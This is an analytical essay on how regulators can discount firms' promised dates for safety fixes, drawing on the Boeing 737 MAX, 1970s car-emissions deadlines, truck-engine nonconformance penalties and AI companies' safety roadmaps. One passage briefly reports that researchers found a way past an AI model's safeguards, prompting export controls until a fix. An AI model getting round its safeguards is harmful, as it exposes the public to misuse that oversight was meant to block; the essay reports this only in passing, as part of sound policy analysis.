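# Discounting industry promises about when mitigations will be ready

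## What does it mean to discount a promised date?

Discounting a promised date means correcting it for the possibility that the mitigation will come late, do less than the firm said it would, or never come. A mitigation is a measure that reduces a harm a product causes or could cause, and the promised date is the day by which the firm says the measure will be ready. For example, a carmaker might say that a cleaner engine will be ready for next year's models, or an AI company might say that a safeguard against misuse will follow some weeks after a launch. Regulators often have to act on such promises.

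Suppose a firm asks to keep selling a product with a known fault and says a fix will arrive in three months. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced nearly this choice at the end of 2018. On October 29, a Boeing 737 MAX, a new airliner, had crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. In November, pilots at American Airlines pressed Boeing for a quick repair. A Boeing official promised them a software update in six weeks, according to a recording of the meeting quoted by the Greenfield Recorder.

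FAA staff were more cautious. In December they expected a fix by July 2019, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA staff also calculated that without a fix, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life. The FAA let the planes keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more. On March 10, 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. Boeing was by then working toward a target of April 12, according to an inspector general's findings reported in Insurance Journal (2020). The FAA cleared the plane to fly again on November 18, 2020. By then the job had grown into a 20-month review of the flight control system, so the November date is a poor measure of how late the original patch was.

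The date matters to a decision like this because it sets how long the public stays exposed. At one crash every two years, a wait of seven months means about 0.3 expected crashes, and a wait of 23 months means about one. That rate is crude. It is too high for 2019 because it averages over an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, when fewer than 400 were in service. It also assumes that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly, which the committee's staff thought far too generous. But whatever the crash rate, expected crashes increase with the length of the wait, so an official who accepts the firm's date also accepts the firm's view of how much harm will happen in the meantime.

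The firm is usually better placed than the regulator to judge this. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired in a simulator. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react to such a fault within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that it told the FAA. Insurance Journal reported that some FAA engineers fully understood how MCAS worked only after the first crash.

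Carmakers had the same advantage in the early 1970s, when they told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they could not meet new emissions limits in time. The head of the EPA complained that the companies seldom explained the adjustments they had made to test engines and usually did not repeat tests, even when a result looked odd. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the companies had to produce the emissions data because they were the ones who had it. A regulator can similarly ask any firm that names a date for readiness evidence, meaning facts that an outsider can check today, such as test results.

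None of this requires bad faith. A firm can be sincere and wrong, and its engineers may not know the date either, though they do know whether anyone has started the work. (Which way firms tend to err depends a good deal on what they stand to gain.)

### Late, never, or less than promised

Slippage is the time between the promised date and actual delivery. Elon Musk's company xAI released a draft of its AI safety framework in February 2025 and set a deadline of May 10 for the final version. It missed that deadline, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. xAI (2025) eventually issued a framework dated August 20, 102 days late, so the final version took about six months instead of the promised three or so.

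Delivery probability is the chance that the promised thing arrives at all, in the form promised. The AI company Anthropic keeps a public archive of its old safety targets, *Previous goals* (2026). One target, due on October 1, 2026, included systematically checking whether a sample of the data used to train its Claude models fitted the company's published principles for Claude. Anthropic ran the check, decided that it caught nothing its existing reviews missed, stopped running it routinely, and retired the goal on October 19. The reason may well be a good one, but anybody who had counted on a standing check still does not have it. An outsider cannot estimate a probability from one outcome like this, and needs a reference class, a set of comparable past promises whose outcomes are known.

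Shortfall is the part of a promise that the firm doesn't deliver. Another target in the same archive was a small-scale trial of how Anthropic's work would run under extreme security, with isolated networks and "commensurate physical security controls". The company moved the deadline for the first phase from May 15 to September 30, 2026. It then reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance but had not focused on the physical controls. In another respect it went further than the first phase required, building prototypes where the plan asked for an inventory and an analysis of costs. The project therefore had both 138 days of slippage and a shortfall. A firm under pressure to meet a date can always do so by delivering less, which reduces slippage but increases shortfall.

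Companies also sometimes finish early. Anthropic had given itself until January 1, 2027 to build an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards as well as outside bounty hunters do. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, but it finished 87 days early. It would be unfair to read much into how many of these examples come from Anthropic, because it publishes its target dates and their outcomes, and no one can count missed dates at a company that doesn't set any.

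One practical reason to keep lateness and non-delivery separate is that an average delay can only include promises that firms eventually kept, because the others have no delivery date. If firms drop their most troubled projects, the average delay falls and their record looks better.

### The other kind of discount

Economists use "discount rate" to mean something else, which is how much less a benefit is worth because it comes later, even if it is sure to come. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance, sets the standard rate at 3.5 percent a year. Of this, 1.5 percentage points cover impatience and a small allowance for catastrophes, and the other 2 reflect the expectation that people will be richer later and will value an extra pound less. For effects on health and life, the rate is 1.5 percent.

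Over three months these rates hardly matter. A safeguard worth 100 today is worth about 99.1 if it is certain to arrive in three months, or about 99.6 at the health rate. But a promised date is uncertain, and no rate of time preference accounts for that. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for judging public spending and regulation, tells officials to correct separately for optimism bias, the "proven tendency for appraisals to be over-optimistic about key assumptions". They lengthen the expected duration of a project, raise its costs and lower its benefits. The longer duration allows for slippage and the lower benefits allow for shortfall, so this correction closely resembles the discount on a promised date.

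### What a missed date means

"The safeguard will be ready by March" can be a forecast, a goal, a commitment or a legal deadline, and the wording may not show which.

A forecast, such as the FAA's estimate of July 2019, states what the speaker expects. When a forecast turns out to be wrong, the forecaster should have less confidence in the next one, but no one has broken a promise.

A goal states what a firm is trying to do. The dates in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety targets, are goals. Anthropic (2026) writes that they are "subject to change", though it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot execute. A firm that misses a goal owes an explanation at most. When Anthropic moved the May 15 date, it explained that it wanted the resources for other security work that it thought would do more good. Anthropic often attaches a forecast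 to a goal by stating its level of confidence, so outsiders can check over time whether the "high confidence" goals are met more often than the "moderate" ones.

A firm binds itself when it makes a commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, sets out the commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety rulebook. Anthropic commits to keep at least a level of protection it calls ASL-3 once its models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. For models able to automate research and development, it commits to *pursue* the relevant goals in the Roadmap, which is much weaker than committing to meet them.

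A firm that breaks a commitment often suffers only damage to its reputation. Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the policy database AGORA, in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the document as a private-sector proposal that nobody has enacted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that neither Anthropic's goals nor its stated commitments are real commitments, because the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. His objection to the company judging itself is fair, but it applies less well to a promise as specific as keeping a named set of protections in place, because an outsider can at least catch a firm abandoning them.

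A legal deadline comes from a statute or an order, and missing it breaks the law. It is about as credible as the penalty people expect for missing it. The US Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required carmakers to cut two pollutants by at least 90 percent for the 1975 model year, and let the EPA keep cars that failed off the market. But that threat was weaker than it looked. About one American job in seven depended on the car, and the D.C. Circuit remarked that the power to shut the industry down "would undoubtedly never be exercised".

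Speakers do not always make clear which of the four they mean. The American Airlines pilots took Boeing's figure of six weeks as a promise, though Boeing could have called it a forecast.

### Two mistakes

A regulator can err by relying on a promised date that the company then misses, or by rejecting one that it would have met. The 737 MAX shows how much harm the first mistake can do. The second is harder to see, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the regulator had accepted the date.

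Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government placed it under export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Anthropic updated the safeguards, and the government lifted the controls 18 days after the model had gone offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Whether the controls were a mistake depends on what attackers would have done in that time, which nobody knows, but customers lost only 18 days of use. The decision would have been much harder if the fix had taken a year.

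In the emissions dispute, the carmakers asked for the 1975 limits to be suspended for a year. Most firms promise that a mitigation will be ready soon, but the carmakers were arguing that theirs was not ready yet. Officials and judges disagreed openly about whether it would be worse to refuse the suspension wrongly or to grant it wrongly. George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, argued that a wrong refusal was the safer error: "You can correct the one; you probably can't correct the other." If nobody could meet the limits, the companies could apply again and the agency could relax them. If the agency granted the year and the technology turned out to exist, the companies would already have relied on the decision.

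The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view. Allen had asked whether the agency could reverse its decision, but the court considered who would be harmed before it did. If the agency relaxed the limits at the last minute, the companies would already have set up their production lines, and Ford, which seemed to be ahead, would suffer most. Ford would have equipped itself for the strict limits, and its cars would have driven worse than those of rivals who had failed to meet them. The National Academy of Sciences expected a year's delay to have only a small effect on total emissions, since 1974 cars already had to emit 80 percent less hydrocarbon and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than cars with no controls. The judges even thought that the strict limits might backfire if drivers disliked the new cars and kept their old, dirtier ones. They concluded that wrongly refusing the delay carried a greater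 risk than wrongly granting it.

Let *T* be the harm from trusting a date that fails and *R* the harm from refusing one that would have held. Trusting is the better bet when the probability that the date holds is above *T* / (*T* + *R*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, that probability must be above 50 percent. If misplaced trust is nine times as harmful, it must be above 90 percent. The judges reasoned in much the same way about proof. They thought the EPA came close to demanding proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the technology was unavailable. They asked the companies to show only that this was more likely than not, because the standard of proof has to reflect the consequences of error. Since they also believed that wrongly refusing the companies was the more harmful mistake, by this formula they could have accepted a probability of unavailability below 50 percent.

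No single threshold can suit every AI safeguard. Users can tolerate a filter against rude answers arriving a month late because the harm is small, but a month without a working safeguard against help with biological weapons could lead to harm that no later fix can undo.

### Why cars, medicines and electricity

The most useful evidence on promised dates comes from car emissions, medicines and electricity. In these industries, authorities collected dates from many firms over many years, and someone later checked what happened. A single case like the 737 MAX cannot show how often dates fail. The rules also ranged from deadlines with an escape clause to automatic fees for lateness, so we can compare their effects. However, none of the three industries has a product whose capabilities change within months. A drug is the same molecule at the end of a long study as it was at the start, and carmakers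 in the 1970s needed about two years to prepare production for a new model year. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) noted that OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model to the public on July 9, 2026. Less than eight weeks later, on September 1, the company told reporters that a coming model, Astra, could spot more security vulnerabilities than its best public model and needed extra safety measures before launch, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026). An AI safeguard that arrives three months late may have to protect a model that its designers never tested it on, so it may also be inadequate, a risk that the older cases do not capture.

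## What happened when carmakers said they could not meet the 1975 emissions standards?

Before the dispute over the 1975 standards, carmakers had already given California regulators a date that proved too pessimistic. In the early 1960s, the state would not require exhaust controls on new cars until it had certified two devices that reached a set emissions level at a reasonable cost. It wanted two so that the first inventor would not get a monopoly. Miller and Solomon (2009) point out in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* that this rule gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their own work.

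In March 1964 the major carmakers said that they could not meet California's new standard until 1967. Three months later the state certified four devices, all from independent manufacturers, so the carmakers had to comply in 1966. In August they announced their own engine modifications, which they said were better than the add-on devices. These would be ready for the 1966 models, a year earlier than the carmakers had said in March.

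The independents had shown California that the carmakers' date was wrong, but they gained nothing from it. No carmaker used their devices, and many of the firms left the business, saying that the state's process was too unreliable to justify the investment.

The quick reversal also made people wonder whether the carmakers had been holding back together. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest companies and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete on pollution controls. The companies settled in October without a trial. The settlement barred them from sharing unpublished technical information about the controls and from filing joint statements with emissions regulators. That made collusion harder, but the historian Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that it also created an "information vacuum" just before the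 federal government needed to know what the industry could do.

### The 1970 deadline and its escape clause

In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, Congress adopted a technology-forcing standard rather than waiting for proven devices. Such a standard legally requires more than existing technology can do, to make firms develop new technology. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, accepted that industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time" (National Research Council, *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions*, 2006). The amendments required 90 percent cuts for 1975 cars, which meant limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides, to 0.4 grams per mile, was due a year later.

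Congress also let the head of the EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year if four conditions held. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest or to public health. The company had to have made "all good faith efforts" to comply. It also had to establish that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough. And a study by the National Academy of Sciences, together with any other information the agency had, must not have indicated that the technology was available.

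Five companies applied in the spring of 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, turned them all down in May, and the four American applicants (Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester) went to court.

### A prediction from three cars

The test results appeared to support the companies. The EPA had data on about 500 test cars, 384 from vehicle manufacturers and the rest from firms that made emission controls. Only one car had met both limits, and none had yet run for 50,000 miles, the distance over which the law required the controls to work.

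Ruckelshaus thought that the results understated what the companies could achieve by 1975, so he predicted how their best systems would perform. Most of those systems used a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe in which metals such as platinum help burn off hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The EPA took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, when the engine had settled down, and multiplied them by a "deterioration factor" to estimate emissions at 50,000 miles. One Chrysler's hydrocarbon emissions at 4,000 miles were 0.27 grams, adjusted for lead in the fuel. The EPA multiplied this by 0.67 to get 0.18 grams, below the limit of 0.41.

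A factor below 1 means that the car emits less as it ages. The EPA assumed that owners would replace the converter once, which would reduce emissions, but the National Academy of Sciences had used a factor of 2.5. With that factor, the same Chrysler would have emitted about 0.68 grams and failed.

The D.C. Circuit found other problems when it ruled in February 1973. The EPA had based its prediction for the whole industry on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car. It had left out some of the Chrysler's readings because it blamed them on malfunctions unrelated to the converter, although cars on the road malfunction too. GM had no test car with the preferred kind of catalyst, so the EPA calculated how a converter tested mainly on Fords would have changed the exhaust from a GM engine that had no converter.

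The judges split the burden of proof between the companies and the EPA. The companies had met their part by producing their test data. Because those data suggested that the companies would miss the standards, and because the prediction was the EPA's own, the agency then had to explain why its method was reliable. The judges rejected GM's argument that only existing technology could count, because the companies' engineers had admitted that they could keep improving their systems during the two years before production. But the judges wanted a prediction rather than a "prophecy", and they noted that the EPA had given no estimate of its margin of error.

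The judges were also stricter because they thought wrongly refusing a suspension was a worse mistake than wrongly granting one. They believed a one-year "safety valve" would make it easier to hold firm afterwards, and they called the 1976 deadline "absolute". They sent the case back without ordering a suspension and gave Ruckelshaus 60 days to decide again.

This rule is demanding but sensible for an outsider who wants to discount a firm's claim. If the firm has produced its data and the outsider disagrees, the outsider has to show how they adjusted the claim.

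### The decision of April 1973

Ruckelshaus held two more weeks of hearings and issued a new decision on April 11. The full text appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). The technology had advanced quickly since the first decision. "We are on a very steep learning curve," a GM witness testified. Six GM cars had now finished 50,000 miles. Three met the limits and two more almost did.

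This time the EPA's staff assessed each family of engines separately and simulated how the results would vary if the companies repeated the tests. They reported only what they could predict with 95 percent confidence. GM could meet the original limits with at least 93 percent of its sales, Ford with 55 percent, American Motors and International Harvester with 26 percent each, and Chrysler with none. Across the industry, at least 66 percent of sales could meet the limits. Ruckelshaus did not think that was enough to satisfy demand for new cars, but he added that the companies could probably do better. The figures were low partly because the court had asked for so much certainty.

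Ruckelshaus concluded that the technology was "probably" good enough to pass the official tests. He still gave carmakers the extra year because of the risk that they would run into trouble putting a new device on more than ten million cars at once. GM said it had compressed its normal procedures so much that "serious unforeseen production problems" were very probable, and a breakdown could have meant layoffs across the economy.

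He wrote that if the carmakers had been the only ones to forecast such problems, "I might well discount that testimony", since they had an obvious interest in painting a dark picture. But Walker Manufacturing, which made the containers for catalysts, strongly shared their fears, and the chemical company W. R. Grace shared them more mildly. Four other suppliers were more optimistic about their own capacity, but none disputed that the process as a whole might go wrong. The suppliers stood to lose money from a delay, so their agreement carried weight with him. I think the most reusable step in his reasoning is to ask whether anyone who would lose out if a regulator accepted a firm's claim supports the claim anyway.

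The Act required interim standards to accompany any suspension. Ruckelshaus set one pair of limits for California, strict enough to require a catalyst on every new passenger car there, and looser limits for the rest of the country.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with no controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 national standard | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1975 interim standard, national | 1.5 | 15 |
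| 1975 interim standard, California | 0.9 | 9 |
| Original 1975 standard | 0.41 | 3.4 |

California accounted for about a tenth of new car sales, so the companies could learn to build catalysts on a smaller scale. Ruckelshaus considered a single intermediate limit for the whole country, but it might have forced the companies with the worst engines to fit catalysts to nearly all their cars while those with the best engines fitted almost none. Ford and GM had proposed starting in California, and he said he was holding them to that proposal.

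Both sides complained about the decision. According to Time, consumer advocate Ralph Nader called it "capitulation", while GM's chairman was "dismayed". Henry Ford II thought it extremely doubtful that Ford could meet even the interim limits across its range without putting "expensive, untried catalysts" on most of its cars.

### The good faith test

Ruckelshaus came close to finding that Chrysler had not tried hard enough. In each of the previous three years, Chrysler had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emissions control as Ford or GM, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. Up to September 1972, all nine of its long-distance test cars for the leading type of catalyst had used converters from Engelhard Industries, and Chrysler said the results were "in the ball park" of the 1975 limits. It then signed up another supplier, Universal Oil Products, whose catalyst it had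 never tested on a car. This seems to have saved about $5 per car.

Engelhard's representative suggested another motive, testifying that Chrysler had turned the company down partly because it had argued too forcefully for catalysts at the 1972 hearings. Ruckelshaus could not determine whether this was true, though he found Engelhard's account of a key meeting more probable than Chrysler's. He did conclude that Chrysler had sacrificed some technical progress to save money.

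He nevertheless concluded, "with serious reservations", that Chrysler had met the good faith test. His decisive reason, he said, was that a finding of bad faith would have denied Chrysler the suspension and might have closed it down in 1975, hurting its workers and suppliers as well as the company. The test was therefore very hard to fail, for much the same reason that nobody expected the government to shut down the whole industry. A smaller penalty, such as a charge on each engine that missed the standard, would have been easier to impose.

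### What rivals could already do

Meanwhile, some foreign companies had engines that met the 1975 limits without a catalyst. Honda's new CVCC engine had a redesigned combustion chamber, and every Honda the EPA tested with it met the limits "with ease". Honda also converted a Chevrolet Vega, a small GM car, which then met the limits and used less fuel than before. Honda said it had done the same with a full-size Chevrolet, though the EPA had not verified this. The maker of Mazda cars had met the limits with a rotary engine, though it used 15 to 17 percent more fuel.

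In *The California Emission Experiment*, Nader argues that these engines prove the American companies did not deserve more time. He also notes that the companies had changed their story. In 1972 they said the limits would shut them down at the start of the 1975 model year, but in 1973 they said the shutdown would come during that model year.

Ruckelshaus accepted that Honda's engine looked superior, but refitting the other companies' factories would take well over five years. Even Honda did not think any American car could have its system by 1975. The engine showed that a car could meet the limits, but not that Detroit could build millions of such cars in two years.

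Ruckelshaus wrote that if the American companies had begun working on other engines early in 1971, large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the original limits. He admitted that this was hindsight and did not accuse the companies of bad faith. Still, a company that ignores an alternative for two years can later say truthfully that it has run out of time, so a regulator should ask when the work began as well as when it will end.

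Miller and Solomon recount that Honda embarrassed its competitors again in 1995. American carmakers had attacked California's new standard for ultra-low-emission vehicles as unrealistically expensive, but Honda announced a gasoline engine that would meet it at a reasonable cost. A Ford spokesperson replied that all manufacturers probably had some vehicles that clean. Carmakers are sometimes right, however, when they say they need more time. California also required that 10 percent of cars sold in 2000 have no emissions, and it had to scale that requirement back, although the rule did speed up work on batteries and hybrids.

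### From 1975 to 1981

The deadline that the judges had called absolute lasted a little over a year. In 1974, after a winter of fuel shortages, Congress moved the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1977 and the nitrogen oxide limit to 1978, and kept the interim standards for 1976 cars. Muskie managed the bill himself. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act of 1974* (1974), he justified it as a way to save energy and give carmakers certainty about the standards for their 1976 models. Congress also let carmakers apply for another one-year suspension.

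The carmakers applied for a delay, and a new problem came up at the EPA's hearings in early 1975. Gasoline contains some sulfur, and catalytic converters, which were supposed to help cars meet the stricter limits, turned part of it into sulfuric acid mist. Because of this problem, Russell Train, who now ran the EPA, postponed those limits to 1978.

In *Statement by the President* (Ford, 1975), President Gerald Ford asked Congress for a much longer delay, with the interim standards frozen through the 1981 model year. He cited sulfuric acid and the cost to buyers. He also wanted cars to be at least 40 percent more fuel-efficient by 1980, and said most experts agreed that tighter limits would hold back fuel economy.

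The evidence on sulfuric acid was thin. In a supporting memo, the Energy Resources Council (1975) quoted an EPA estimate that in average weather the acid could become a serious health problem by the 1981 model year, even under the interim standards. The council also conceded that nobody could yet measure accurately how much acid cars emitted or how much people breathed in. The fuel argument is harder to judge. In 1973 GM had testified that cars with catalysts would use no more fuel than current cars, and Chrysler had called its own estimate of a 3 percent fuel loss "negligible". But the question in 1975 was how much more fuel cars would use if they had to meet stricter standards, including for nitrogen oxides.

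The companies had a better case on nitrogen oxides. The Energy Resources Council thought a dual catalyst was the most promising way to meet the final limits, but part of it was a converter like those already producing sulfuric acid. If the government also limited the acid, carmakers would most likely need a three-way catalyst, which removes all three pollutants at once. A three-way catalyst works only if the engine keeps the mixture of air and fuel within about half a percent of the ideal, but in normal production the mixture varied by 7 to 10 percent. Carmakers would need an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a system to correct the mixture continuously. According to the memo, both were still in early development.

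Congress did not adopt Ford's plan, but in 1977 it amended the Act again. The final deadlines were 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, according to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. They attribute the repeated delays to "serious opposition" from the carmakers, who had been saying they could not both meet the limits and improve mileage. Congress also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams to 1.0.

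| Decision | Who moved the date | Old model year | New model year | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1973 | EPA | 1975 for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide | 1976 | Risk of production breakdowns |
| 1974 | Congress | 1976 for all three pollutants | 1977 for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide; 1978 for nitrogen oxides | Energy shortages; certainty for carmakers |
| March 1975 | EPA | 1977 for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide | 1978 | Sulfuric acid from converters |
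| 1977 | Congress | 1978 for all three pollutants | 1980 for hydrocarbons; 1981 for the other two | Carmakers' opposition, including over fuel economy |

### Did the deadline fail?

The hydrocarbon limit took effect five model years late and the carbon monoxide limit six. The nitrogen oxide limit was five years late and allowed two and a half times as much pollution as Congress had first demanded. In the meantime, the national standard let each new car emit nearly four times as much hydrocarbon as the original limit, and more than four times as much carbon monoxide.

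According to figures collected by the National Research Council, no new cars had a catalyst in the 1974 model year, but 81 percent had the first kind, the oxidizing catalyst, in 1975. Ruckelshaus had estimated, according to Time, that only a tenth of the cars sold outside California would need one, which works out to about 19 percent nationwide. One likely explanation for the difference is that carmakers had been cutting emissions by adjusting engines in ways that made cars drive worse and burn more fuel, and catalysts let them reverse some of those adjustments.

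So in a single year the companies did most of what GM had warned against. This makes the fear of production breakdowns look exaggerated, but it doesn't prove that they could have met the original deadline. A catalyst that could get a car down to 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons might not have got it down to 0.41, and the looser limits also let carmakers leave catalysts off about a sixth of their cars.

The interim standards achieved a good part of the original aim on time. The original 1975 standard would have lowered the 1974 limits by 2.59 grams per mile for hydrocarbons and 24.6 grams per mile for carbon monoxide. The national interim standard required 58 percent of the hydrocarbon cut and 53 percent of the carbon monoxide cut. When the stricter limits took effect in 1981, 69 percent of new cars had three-way catalysts, fuel injection or both.

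The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave consider the policy a success. Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, studied how the 1970 Act brought advanced controls into American cars. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compared the Act with the government's 1969 airbag mandate, which covered the same companies at about the same time but turned out quite differently. They argue that how officials carry out such a policy strongly affects whether the technology is developed and spreads. Lee and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the argument, in which Gerard and Lave said the EPA was more credible because it needed an act of Congress to delay its standards, whereas the road safety agency could delay its own.

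Lee and colleagues object that this treats the technology as a "black box". Airbags and catalysts may have differed in how hard they were to develop and in how closely carmakers had to work with suppliers. I would add that the EPA had some freedom to delay the standards, since it granted one-year delays itself in 1973 and 1975. But it could grant only a year at a time, and it had to set interim limits whenever it did. A company that won a suspension therefore still had to meet a stricter standard in 1975 than in 1974.

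I think the deadline succeeded in getting catalysts onto cars, but it was a poor forecast of when cars would meet the limits. It is hard to believe that carmakers would have gone from no catalysts to 81 percent in one year without the deadline. California's earlier policy of waiting for proven devices had produced much less, and the National Research Council notes that European regulators required new controls only after those controls had succeeded in the American market.

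The carmakers were asking for more time, and they understated how ready they were, whereas a firm that wants permission to sell now has an incentive to overstate it. An outsider should therefore have moved the carmakers' dates earlier, but it is difficult to say by how much. In 1964 the right adjustment was a year. In 1973 every carmaker told the EPA that catalysts could not yet meet the 1975 limits, while the agency was 95 percent confident that GM could meet them with at least 93 percent of its sales. Nobody found out who was right, because the limits did not apply to the cars that GM built in 1975.

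## What happens when a firm may sell before its fix is ready, for a fee?

In 1977 Congress gave makers of trucks and large engines an option that carmakers had lacked in their dispute over the 1975 standards. Under section 206(g) of the Clean Air Act, they could still sell engines that missed a new emissions standard by paying a charge on each one, called a nonconformance penalty. EPA's *Nonconformance Penalties for On-Highway Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2012) traces the idea to the *International Harvester* case. Strict standards could force a slow company out of the market, and the agency says that without some relief for such companies it might have had to set standards more cautiously. With a penalty available, it could keep the deadline for the whole industry and charge only the firms that missed it.

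### How the charge works

The EPA lets makers pay a penalty instead of meeting a standard when the standard has become harder to meet, meeting it takes substantial work, and at least one maker is likely to fail for technological rather than economic reasons. The regulations call such a maker a "technological laggard". But according to the EPA's draft technical document *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), once the penalty exists for a class of engines, any maker in that class may use it. A company that could have complied can therefore pay instead.

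The EPA sets an upper limit on emissions, usually the previous standard, and will not certify an engine above it for any fee. Below that limit, the fee depends on how far the engine misses the new standard. The maker must measure this by testing engines from its own assembly line, 24 of them under the main sampling plan in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonconformance Penalties for Gasoline-Fueled and Diesel Heavy-Duty Engines and Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, so a promise to do better next year does not lower the fee.

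Congress required the charge to "remove any competitive disadvantage" to makers that comply. The EPA therefore bases it on the cost of compliance, not on the damage the pollution does. The agency estimates how much more a compliant engine costs to build and run than an engine at the upper limit, using a maker with unusually high costs. Running costs matter because truck buyers pay for fuel, so a dirtier engine that burns less of it can win customers even at the same price.

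The standard that applied in 2012 allowed 0.20 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour, a unit of engine work, and the upper limit was 0.50. In its September 2012 rule, the EPA put the average cost of compliance at $10,729 per gram and multiplied it by 1.173 to reflect a high-cost maker. For an engine that emitted 0.30 grams, the first-year charge was:

1.173 × $10,729 × (0.30 − 0.20) = $1,259

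The charge at the upper limit was $3,775, nearly double the $1,919 the EPA had proposed in January. The estimates below show why it rose.

| Extra lifetime cost of a compliant engine | January 2012 | September 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | $0 | $8,833 |
| Exhaust fluid | $1,374 | −$6,191 |
| Hardware, research and warranty | $545 | $1,081 |
| Repairs | $0 | $52 |
| Total | $1,919 | $3,775 |

Exhaust fluid is a urea solution that helps a catalyst remove nitrogen oxides. In January the EPA expected it to cost about as much per gallon as diesel. By September it expected diesel to cost at least a dollar more. At those prices, a maker allowed to emit 0.50 grams would tune its engine to save fuel and use extra fluid to clean up the exhaust. Nobody was selling such an engine, so the EPA had to estimate the costs of a hypothetical one. Although the charge was based on rivals' costs, it depended heavily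 on a forecast of fuel prices, which made it less objective than it sounds.

The charge also rises each year with inflation, plus an amount that depends on how many engines in the class used the penalty the year before. The EPA thought the top charge could pass $5,000 by 2015. A maker that later certifies a compliant engine can get back part of the charge attributed to engineering and development. A maker can keep paying for any number of years, so the pressure to comply comes from the rising charge rather than a final deadline.

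### Navistar runs out of credits

The 2012 penalty existed because of one company, Navistar. In 2001 the EPA had ordered a 95 percent cut in nitrogen oxides from heavy diesel engines by 2010. Most makers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on selective catalytic reduction, which uses the exhaust fluid. Navistar relied instead on exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine so less nitrogen oxide forms.

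Navistar's engines did not meet the emissions standard in 2010. It could still sell them because it had a supply of credits, which makers could bank by cutting emissions early and spend later. In October 2011 it told the EPA that its credits would run out sometime in 2012. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Navistar said it would have to stop making its heaviest trucks and their engines for the US market without the option to pay a penalty.

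The EPA estimated that Navistar might have as little as three to four months left. On January 31, 2012, it issued an interim rule that let makers sell engines emitting up to 0.50 grams if they paid $1,919 per engine. The agency skipped the usual public comment period, saying there was no time.

Mack, Volvo and other rivals sued, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the interim rule on June 12. Judge Brown (2012), in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, accepted the rivals' description of its only purpose: "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices". The court found no emergency that could justify skipping public comment. It also learned that Navistar was still using credits to sell some engines seven months after its warning, so the EPA's estimate had been too pessimistic. (The penalties had helped the credits last, since Navistar was paying them in some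 markets.)

The judges struck down the rule because of how the EPA had made it, but they were also "highly skeptical" that the charge and upper limit protected companies that had complied. The EPA's later figures partly support this doubt. A high-cost rival that retuned its compliant engine to emit 0.50 grams could have saved $3,775 over the engine's life and paid a charge of only $1,919. Navistar's advantage was probably smaller, because its engines lacked the catalyst system that helps save fuel. The EPA noted that no rival had produced evidence of Navistar gaining market share or profit.

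On July 6, less than a month after the ruling, Navistar announced that it would adopt the catalyst system, with the first engines due in early 2013. The EPA issued its final rule, which included the higher charge, on September 5.

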